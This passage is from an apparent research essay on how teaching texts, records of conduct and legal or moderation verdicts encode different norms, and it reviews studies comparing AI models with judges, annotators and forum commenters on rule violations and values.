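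Their own interpretation is that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt. A mistaken description is only a mistake about the world, whereas a mistaken finding of violation could harm somebody. This can be written as a threshold. Let q be a person's confidence that the dog counts as large, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation. Reporting a violation has the lower expected cost when

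qM > (1 − q)F, which means q > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. Someone who is 60% confident that the dog is large would then describe it as large but would not find a violation.

If this is right, the judging group was applying a norm about how sure one should be before finding against somebody, and none of the four codes contains it. Criminal courts explicitly require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An apartment's pet policy usually states no standard of proof, but tenants would probably notice if the landlord enforced it without one.

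The interpretation remains a hypothesis. In *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team didn't explicitly test why the gap occurs. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada, and their judgements had no consequences for real tenants. The researchers also filled the groups largely one after another instead of assigning participants at random, although the difference remained when they controlled for age and gender where they had those details. They chose items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary set of photographs, which would include more clear cases. Zewe raises the possibility of higher bail and longer sentences, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with lawyers or judges.

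### Three meanings of "descriptive"

Balagopalan and colleagues call the fact group's labels "descriptive" and the judging group's "normative". Other researchers who study labelling use "descriptive" differently, and both uses differ from the word's ordinary meaning in ethics.

| Where the term appears | "Descriptive" | The contrasting term |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics in general | What people do or approve of | "Prescriptive": what people ought to do |
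| Röttger and colleagues | Annotators give their own opinion | "Prescriptive": annotators apply the dataset maker's guidelines |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Annotators report features without seeing a rule | "Normative": annotators decide whether an item breaks a rule |

The middle row comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), in which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether to survey opinion or apply one policy. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs a survey of opinion, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow that policy. Without this decision, a dataset records neither a clear range of opinion nor a consistent policy.

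The same label can be "descriptive" in one of these senses and not in another. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive because the annotators in both assess facts, however subjective. That is debatable, since Röttger's prescriptive group answered the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", which is close to asking whether the post breaks a rule. But nothing in the question implies that something will happen to the post or its writer.

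Röttger and colleagues compared the paradigms by giving 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators in three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The first two agreement figures look high only because most posts received the same label. Annotators choosing labels at random in the same proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time. Annotators given a short definition disagreed as much as those given none, and on mostly the same posts, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions. Those given detailed guidelines labelled posts consistently.

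A short code leaves most close decisions to whoever applies it. Social media companies guide these decisions with much longer documents, such as the 300 pages of guidance for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021, but even those can't cover every post. Model specifications, which are codes for AI systems, also leave gaps, and precise wording doesn't guarantee that the public agrees with them. The 93.7% shows only that the annotators could follow the guidelines, not that they approved of them.

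Most datasets also do not record which guideline an annotator relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label, so that anyone can see which rule a decision was based on. Judges do something similar when they give written reasons, but experiments with real judges suggest that these reasons can leave out something that affected the decision.

### Judges, precedent and sympathy

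Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar point) supported the lower court's decision, and whether the papers described the defendant sympathetically. The defendant's character and background had no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the description of the defendant.

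The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, who each spent 55 minutes on the case. If half of them saw each defendant, a 45-point difference is about seven judges, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

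Other experiments also found that sympathy affects judges' decisions. Judicial oaths require judges to set aside their feelings towards the parties, as Rachlinski and colleagues (2015) note in *Heart Versus Head*. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the researchers describe asking judges whether a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate was constitutional. Judges were more likely to strike down the policy when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although the ruling would apply to all inmates.

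Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. Its decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students in the same experiment had shown a similar pattern, while professional judges had shown the opposite one. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

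A second experiment on judges, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), complicates the comparison. It gave 61 federal judges a car accident case that turned on which state's law applied. Some had to use the traditional rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs, and others a looser modern standard, which selects the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers again found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions, but this time no effect of sympathy.

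The judges' decisions still followed patterns. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even when the applicable law seemed to require a cap. In a 2023 summary, Spamann and Klerman write that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard also tended to decide as the traditional rule would require. A dataset of outcomes would reflect a tendency to compensate injured people or to follow a familiar rule, which the text of the law would not show.

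Posner's follow-up experiment gave language models a choice-of-law case of this kind. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report of a lecture by Posner, says that the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and made occasional errors. "Mistake" is a fair word where a clear rule gives one answer, but under a standard that deliberately leaves room for judgment, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the law allows.

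Posner's explanation is that language models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. In the war crimes experiment, for example, a model trained on the judges' written reasons would learn from discussions of precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, and from nothing about the defendant's character, which apparently did affect them. In this respect, published opinions are more like teaching texts than records of how judges decide.

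However, nobody has isolated training data as the cause, and there is evidence that instructions matter. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Unlike in Posner and Saran's test, the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or predict a judge's decision. They could evidently apply more than one norm, but tended to apply only the one named in the instructions.

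Their consistency also depends on having a rule to follow. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether to break a contract for a more profitable opportunity when the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party rather than ruling on a case. The law sets what a party owes for breaking a contract but leaves the choice to the party, and the systems' advice on that choice varied widely.

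A developer can also train on votes instead of opinions. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned a model on fifteen years of material from the US Supreme Court and describes it as learning the justices' personalities, preferences and legal commitments. The model correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes in the most recent term. The Court usually reverses the decisions it reviews, so always predicting reversal would also beat a coin toss. Still, to predict individual justices well, a model has to learn how they differ, even though they all interpret the same statutes and constitution.

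Some laws refer back to the community's own norms. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, for instance when deciding if a driver was careless. Legal scholars disagree about who this person is. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites some who see a community ideal and others who think reasonableness is "partly statistical and partly prescriptive", a mixture of what people commonly do and what they ought to do. In such cases, the written rule leaves much of the norm for juries and judges to decide. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that researchers found chatbots close to people in some judgments of this kind, but with worrying differences.

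### Engineers and the ACM code

Unlike the law that judges apply, a professional code has to influence people whose main job isn't applying rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code of ethics changes what software developers say they would do.

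The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Roughly half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and read a short version with a link to the full text. The rest learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from developers' questions on an online forum.

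Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%) would build such software.

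The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a standard calculation, those figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 24 among people who read the code. Other scenarios left little room for improvement. In one, 147 of the 168 participants chose to stay late at work rather than copy company data to a personal drive. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other professions that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

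Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them would have built the software. The counts imply that 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers suggest that known cases may influence developers more than principles do. But they didn't assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned it, so the comparison includes only students.

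These answers describe what people said they would do, not what they did. Even so, they are a reason not to use the decisions of people who work under a code as a substitute for the code. A record of these professionals' choices would show considerable willingness to cheat regulators, whichever group it came from.

### Cases that never reach a decision

Even if judges and moderators applied their codes perfectly, their decisions would give a distorted picture of the code, because most conduct never comes before them. The distortion begins with settlement. Suppose that a claimant sues for an amount J and thinks the chance of winning is p, while the defendant puts the claimant's chance at d. Each side would pay C for a trial. The claimant should accept any offer above pJ − C, and the defendant should be willing to pay up to dJ + C. No settlement satisfies both when

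pJ − C > dJ + C, which means (p − d)J > 2C

If $10,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $1,500, the parties go to trial only when the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 30 points higher than the defendant's estimate of that chance. If both sides think the claimant has a 90% chance, any payment between $7,500 and $10,500 suits both, and no court rules on the case. If the claimant's estimate is 70% and the defendant's is 30%, the claimant will accept no less than $5,500 and the defendant will offer no more than $4,500, so they go to trial. Real parties also care about publicity, delay and principle, but clear cases still tend to settle, while uncertain ones tend to reach a judge.

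The effect on a dataset can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes under the apartment pet code, 800 involve an obvious violation, 150 obviously involve none, and 50 could go either way. The owners in the first group give in, the landlord drops the second group, and a tribunal decides the third, finding a violation in half. Violations then appear in 50% of the published decisions but in 82.5% of all the disputes. A model trained on the decisions would also have no examples of an obvious violation, much as a model trained on *Goofus and Gallant* has no examples of bank robbery.

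Changing the rules can change which cases go to trial. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 aimed to limit judges' discretion and make sentences more equal. According to *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, an unintended result was that most criminal defendants took plea deals instead of going to trial and facing sentences under the new guidelines. Guilty pleas were already common before the act, so the act can't be the only cause. But someone comparing trial verdicts from before and after it would be comparing different groups of defendants as well as different rules.

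Other violations never become disputes, because nobody reports them. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers told management they objected to the emissions software but didn't go to the authorities. While a violation is known only inside the company, no regulator can rule on it, and a dataset of rulings would look the same as if the company had complied.

Decisions can also come with little explanation. As Balagopalan and colleagues point out, juries usually return a verdict without separate findings of fact, and many officials give reasons for allowing or refusing a tax deduction only if somebody challenges the decision. A model trained on these outcomes would get no direct information about which feature of the case mattered.

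Unenforced rules are the most ambiguous, because a rule with no recorded violations may be one that everybody follows or one that everybody breaks while the authorities ignore it. Where enforcement is uneven, the record partly reflects how the enforcers behave. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers trained it on rearrests because nobody has a record of all reoffending. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, people there will be rearrested more often for the same conduct, and the system will rate them as more likely to reoffend.

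## Do the sources encode different values?

Nobody appears to have compared teaching texts, conduct records and case verdicts on equal terms. These sources could differ in which acts count as acceptable, how strict the standard is, or which values people cite as reasons. There is reasonable evidence that strictness differs. The evidence about reasons is indirect, and the evidence about which acts count as acceptable is too weak to support a conclusion.

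### What a fair comparison needs

To show that the kind of source matters, a researcher has to hold everything else constant, including the acts covered, the culture, the period and the scoring scale. A comparison of *Goofus and Gallant* with r/AmItheAsshole would not hold the acts constant, because the strip is about a boy's manners and the forum is mostly about adults' quarrels.

A difference in topics is easy to mistake for a difference in values. In a hypothetical example, a researcher takes 100 entries from an etiquette guide and 100 from a forum, and counts how many are favourable to the act they describe.

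| Topic | Guide: entries | Guide: favourable | Forum: entries | Forum: favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a stranger | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Refusing a relative's request | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All entries | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The guide looks much more approving than the forum, but the two agree exactly on each topic. The gap of 30 points arises only because the guide has more entries about helping strangers. Let w be the share of a source's entries that deal with a topic, a the share of those entries that are favourable, and A the favourable share overall. Then

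A₁ − A₂ = Σ (w₁ − w₂)(a₁ + a₂)/2 + Σ (a₁ − a₂)(w₁ + w₂)/2

where the sums run over the topics. The first sum is the part of the gap due to topics, and the second is the part due to approval. In the example, the first sum is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.30 and the second is zero.

Matching the sources by topic may not be enough, because people tend to bring hard cases to a forum. A guide might recommend giving a stranger directions, while someone on a forum asks whether to let a stranger sleep on the sofa. The researcher therefore has to match individual acts, and some acts have no match. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) separates explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, from implicit norms, which a community has no standard wording for, such as how far apart to stand in conversation. A record of where people stand would show the norm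 about distance, but a guide might not mention it.

Opinions from different sources can be compared on a common scale. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used the share of people in favour of each topic in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. To check the survey's consistency, they repeatedly resampled answers from the same country, and the results correlated at only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. A correlation of 0.75 between two sources therefore need not mean that their values differ, though the exact figures depend on sample size. Records of conduct can be placed on this scale only with further assumptions about how conduct relates to approval.

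Researchers often compare sources indirectly, by training a model on each one and questioning the models. They need to start from the same model each time. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models built on different base models kept different value biases even after training on identical preference data.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses another design, asking the same models both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" about the same situations. This is a good way to compare the injunctive and descriptive norms a model has learned, but it can't show which sources the model learned them from.

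### Which acts count as acceptable

One early project, *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), did use the same acts and the same scale for every source. The team used a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They retrained it separately on Reuters news from three periods, digitised books from three periods, and a collection that combined religious books with the constitutions of 193 countries. Religious books and constitutions consist largely of teaching text, whereas news mostly reports what people did.

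For each act, the researchers filled in ten questions, such as "Should I kill people?", and computed

score = cos(q, yes) − cos(q, no)

where q, yes and no stand for the encoder's numbers for the question and the two possible answers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The average over the ten questions is the act's score, and a higher score means that the act is more acceptable. The table gives the ranks of some acts, from 1 for the most acceptable to 125 for the least.

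| Act | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books 1800–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to church | 19 | 27 | 11 | 57 |
| Love my parents | 83 | 70 | 35 | 44 |
| Trust humans | 92 | 13 | 65 | 22 |
| Kill time | 76 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Kill people | 123 | 84 | 67 | 122 |
| Steal money | 122 | 101 | 110 | 112 |
| Be moral | 68 | 53 | 121 | 113 |

As expected, going to church has its highest ranks in the religious and constitutional texts, and stealing money ranks low everywhere. But the two news collections come from the same news agency, about twelve years apart, and each has about 12 million sentences. Between them, trusting humans rose from 92nd to 13th and killing time from 76th to first. Because ranks can change this much within one kind of source, a similar difference between news and religious texts is not good evidence that they encode different values.

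Other ranks make no sense as values. In the religious and constitutional texts, going to sleep came last, just below being an evil person. Travelling to Germany came second, although the collection never mentions it. The collections also differed in topic, period and size, ranging from about 107,000 sentences to 231 million. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score partly depends on tone, since adding enough flattering adjectives to "harm people" turned its score from negative to positive. Their follow-up with BERT, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), produced scores that correlated strongly with people's ratings, so the general approach can work. However, the follow-up did not compare sources.

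A more recent experiment varied the source and kept the starting model the same. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used answers to the World Values Survey, Wikipedia articles about regional customs and history, and the stories in NormAd, which a language model had written from a guide to local customs. The survey answers are mostly endorsements, and NormAd is closer to a teaching text. For each of ten linguistic-cultural settings, such as Korean and Arabic, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model.

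They then tested the adapters on 68,607 texts that annotators had labelled as offensive or not. They also wanted to know whether each adapter did best on texts from its own culture, so they computed

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. D is 1 if no adapter beats the local one anywhere. The table gives the average F1, a measure that penalises both missed offensive texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, with D in brackets.

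| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29.6 (0.76) | 39.2 (0.81) | 48.1 (0.92) |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 (0.81) | 36.7 (0.83) | 44.2 (0.89) |
| NormAd | 38.4 (0.85) | 37.1 (0.79) | 48.3 (0.91) |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 (0.89) | 40.0 (0.83) | 47.7 (0.94) |
| All three | 38.2 (0.76) | 37.9 (0.73) | 44.1 (0.86) |

NormAd made the biggest difference to Llama, especially when combined with the survey. Adding it to the survey barely changed the other two models' F1, and adding Wikipedia to that combination lowered both measures for all three models. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that stories of specific situations help a model keep cultures distinct. D is a poor measure of this, though, because if training left all ten adapters identical, every ratio in the formula would be 1 and D would be perfect. Qwen's high D scores could mean that training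 hardly changed it.

Llama's improvement may also have little to do with values. It gave unusable answers to 21% of the questions before any training and to 11% after training on the survey. NormAd's task, giving a verdict on a short story, is closer to the offensiveness test than a survey question is, so training on it may have taught Llama how to answer. Training data could severely affect the form of a model's answers. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, Gemma scored 45 after training on the survey but 8 after training on NormAd, well below chance.

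The experiment shows that changing the source can change what a model does. But judging whether a text is offensive is different from judging whether an act is acceptable, and the results don't identify any act on which the survey and the stories disagree.

### How strict the standard is

Two sources can agree that too much television is bad and still disagree about how much is too much. The best evidence for such a difference comes from Balagopalan and colleagues, who found more violations when a program applied a rule than when people did. They held the acts, culture, period and scale constant. But they compared two ways of applying a written rule, not a teaching text with verdicts that people reached without one.

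The ordinary word "normal" seems to describe a standard somewhere between what people practise and what they teach. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 online participants about 20 activities. A third guessed the average amount of each activity, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount.

| Activity | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
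| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 8.43 | 2.75 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 6.77 | 7.31 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 51.97 | 67.67 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 27.26 | 2.31 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 18.47 | 3.97 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the activities, compared with the third that the researchers would expect by chance. In their statistical model, a 10% higher average raises the normal amount by about 7%, and a 10% higher ideal raises it by about 3%. The average therefore has more influence, and for bullying and late doctors the ideal seems to have had almost none. The researchers chose activities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

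Someone who watches television for three and a half hours a day would be below average, above the normal amount and far above the ideal. A model that learned its limit from viewing logs would find nothing to criticise, while one that learned it from a health guide probably would. (The averages here are participants' guesses, so an actual log might give a different figure.)

People also mix the average with the ideal when they learn about something new. Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. They varied both the average length and the length that earned the best grade. Both influenced participants asked to produce a normal stagnar. Participants asked to produce an average one were not influenced by the best length, so people can separate the two when the question requires it. The choice of word also matters.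 When participants rated amounts as large or small, amounts began to count as large at a point much closer to the average than to the ideal (3.83 hours for television).

This makes a written description of conduct different from a log. A writer who calls three hours of television normal has probably already adjusted the figure towards the ideal. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, gives a less obvious example. "A teacher tries to help her students" has the form of a description, but someone might say it to a teacher who has just insulted a student. A model that learns from such sentences picks up some of what people teach, even if its training data contains no etiquette guides. Replacing guides with written accounts of everyday life would therefore probably change the standard less than replacing them with logs.

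Language models may mix the average and the ideal as well. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and the first number that came to mind for many of the same activities. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. They report p = 0.033, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.065.

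GPT-4 seems to have given a small number whatever the question was, which undermines this result. Its first numbers include 3.7 calories a day, $2.88 of tax evasion and 3.6 glances at a phone. In the 36 categories, the ideal is usually below the average and the average is usually above three, so a program that always answered "3" would be on the ideal side in 26 of them, two more than GPT-4.

A second experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues avoids this problem. They told the model about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours a week 100 people spent on it, with an average of 45. In one version, longer hours earned better grades and the prompt described the hobby as healthy; in another, shorter hours earned better grades. The model reported the average accurately in both, but the first number it gave shifted towards the ideal.

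*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests another reason why a model's first number might miss the average. Training a model to follow instructions can leave it unable to produce answers in the proportions it correctly states. That could explain an error, but not why the error favours the ideal. The prompt also stressed how good or bad the hobby was, so the model may have treated the request for a number as a request for advice.

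Models sometimes treat the two kinds of norm differently. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested how well models predict how people react to someone who breaks a norm, and how people think one should react. For close relationships, the average F1 score (out of 1) was 0.69 for how people react and 0.62 for how they think one should react. For weaker ties, the scores were 0.56 and 0.46. The paper concludes that models are better at picking up patterns of behaviour from their training data than at representing expectations about what is right. The gap could also arise because people disagree more about how one should react, which would make their answers harder to predict from any source.

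### Which values people cite as reasons

Two people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might say that a man was entitled to keep his bus seat because he was tired, and another because nobody has a duty to give one up. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the reasons that commenters on r/AmItheAsshole gave with those that language models gave. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and analysed 1,618 of them. To prevent models from recalling the forum's answers, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post and kept only those whose rewritten versions it never identified as coming from the forum.

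Ten models, all since superseded, judged each dilemma as many times as the commenters had, which was 32 on average. A classifier then identified the values in each explanation, and the researchers grouped these into 60. The table gives each value's share of all the values mentioned.

| Value | Models | Commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
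| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten most frequent values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for the models and the commenters, but the models cited them far more often. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because many different people wrote the comments and only ten models wrote the other explanations. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models saw shortened retellings with fewer details to comment on.

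Commenters and models also differed in how often they called the conduct acceptable, by 22 percentage points on average, even when the researchers pooled all ten models. The gap was small where commenters nearly all agreed, and about 30 points where they were evenly split. Chance accounts for part of this, since two groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* identifies a difficulty that could account for more. A model that gives the same verdict 32 times might still report, if asked, that readers would be divided.

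Russo and colleagues narrowed both gaps by changing the values in the prompt. They told the models to judge each dilemma by a profile of a few values, drawn at random in proportion to how often commenters cited them on that topic. The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, and the ten most frequent values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built in the same way from six broad moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty, did not help, so more varied prompts alone don't explain the improvement. This is some evidence that the values people cite are connected to their verdicts, but it is weakened by the fact that the researchers built the profiles from comments in the same dataset they used for the test.

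None of this compares a teaching text with a forum. The models had learned from both kinds of source and from preference data, so their heavy reliance on autonomy could have come from any of these. An audit of preference data might help to identify the source. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 conversations from a dataset released by Anthropic, then trained a classifier to label the rest of that dataset and two others. Seeking information and acquiring knowledge were generally the most common values, and justice and rights the least common, at under 2% in every dataset.

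These labels seem to describe what users asked about, not what the people choosing between answers preferred. A question about which branch of the military is largest counted as "wisdom/knowledge". The researchers even put one preferred answer that went along with a request to make society worse for women under "civility and tolerance", while pointing out that it was unethical. If the labels captured preferences, their shares should differ between the preferred and rejected answers, but "wisdom/knowledge" made up 33.84% of the preferred set and 33.71% of the rejected set, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both.

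That could mean the two sets express the same values, which would fit the finding in *Value Drifts* that preferred and rejected answers differ little. But both answers in a pair follow the same request, and the classifier read only about the first hundred words of each conversation, so it may often have labelled two nearly identical passages. For OpenAI's WebGPT dataset, the researchers used the first answer listed, whether or not people had preferred it.

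Later audits examined trained reward models instead of the datasets. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that even similarly trained reward models differ in what they score highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces some of these differences to the base models, so auditing a reward model alone can't show which values came from the feedback.

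The existing results can't be combined because each project used its own list of values. Al Nahian and colleagues labelled *Goofus and Gallant* with 27 values from the Kiesel taxonomy, Russo and colleagues sorted the forum's reasons into 60 values, and Obi and colleagues used seven. Autonomy could look rare in one source only because that source's list has no separate entry for it. To compare the sources, a researcher could apply a single classifier to explanations of why Gallant behaved well and to forum comments on similar acts, but people would first have to write the explanations for the strip.

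## Which source better predicts what people endorse?

When two sources differ, a researcher needs a separate measure of endorsement to tell which is closer to what people approve of. The simplest is to ask people in private, when they have no audience to please, but a single answer can be a slip or a passing mood. Asking the same question on several days shows how firmly people hold a view. Asking again after they have had time to think, or have learned something relevant, gets closer to a considered view. These measures can disagree, since someone may give the same answer five days in a row and then change it after a short discussion.

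### How steady the target is

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people the same moral questions. Participants read about two kidney patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight features, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

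Participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

This limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose that a person gives their usual answer to a pair with probability s. Someone who knew the usual answer and always predicted it would be right with probability s. Someone who knew only one earlier answer would be right with probability

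s² + (1 − s)²

because two answers match if both are the usual one or neither is. At s = 0.94, these figures are 94% and 89%. At s = 0.80, they are 80% and 68%. The true ceiling for hard cases is probably lower, because people look more consistent than they are when they answer only a few times. A participant who tossed a coin over the same pair six times would, on average, seem to favour one patient 66% of the time.

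Averaging over many people doesn't remove the problem. If 90% of a population usually approve of an act, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time, a survey will find 74% approval (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A source that correctly put the figure at 90% would look wrong when compared with the survey.

Predictors also did worse on participants whose answers were less stable. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model fine-tuned on everybody's choices, the difference was 5 points. Part of this difference follows from how the groups were defined, since erratic answers put a person in the unstable group and also make that person hard to predict.

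It is unclear how many of the changes were mistakes. The steadiest participants relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them, which could mean they were getting tired or had worked out what they thought. As Keswani and colleagues point out, it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. A developer who averages a person's answers treats a change of mind as noise. Using only the latest answer avoids that problem, but may count a mistake as the person's new view.

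### Traditional tales and present-day attitudes

If teaching texts capture what a society approves of, its tales should predict its members' attitudes. Many traditional tales seem to teach norms. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* classifies about 70% of 89 stories from seven forager societies as concerning social behaviour. In *Folklore*, Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) tested whether tales predict attitudes, using the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of 2,564 motifs (recurring images or episodes) from the oral traditions of 958 societies.

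To measure attitudes to cheating, Michalopoulos and Xue had online workers read 281 motifs about tricks and deception. The workers found antisocial behaviour in 224 of them. The trickster succeeded in 46% of these and failed in 36%, and the rest left the outcome open. For each country, the researchers compared how often tricksters failed with how often they succeeded. They measured gender norms in a similar way, by comparing how often men and women appear as dominant, submissive, physically active or busy at home.

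They then compared these measures with modern data on whole countries, and with surveys of second-generation immigrants in Europe whose parents came from the same country. The immigrant surveys are the better test because they allow comparisons between people who live under the same laws and institutions but inherited different stories. The table gives the change in each outcome, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in the folklore measure. For scale, the last column gives the chance of putting two countries or two people in the right order, which is 1/2 + arcsin(|β|)/π if each figure β is treated as a correlation between two normally distributed quantities.

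| Outcome | What it measures | Effect size | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in most people, by country | A belief about others | 0.35 | about 61% |
| Women's participation in the workforce, by country | Conduct | −0.39 | about 63% |
| Immigrants' children's views on women's work | Endorsement | 0.05 to 0.10 | about 52 to 53% |

Only the last row measures endorsement. The survey asked whether men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and whether women should cut down on paid work for their family's sake. Tales with dominant men and submissive women predicted more agreement, but they were little better than chance at predicting which of two individuals would agree more. Individuals vary much more than country averages do, so the small figure doesn't show that tales predict approval worse than they predict conduct.

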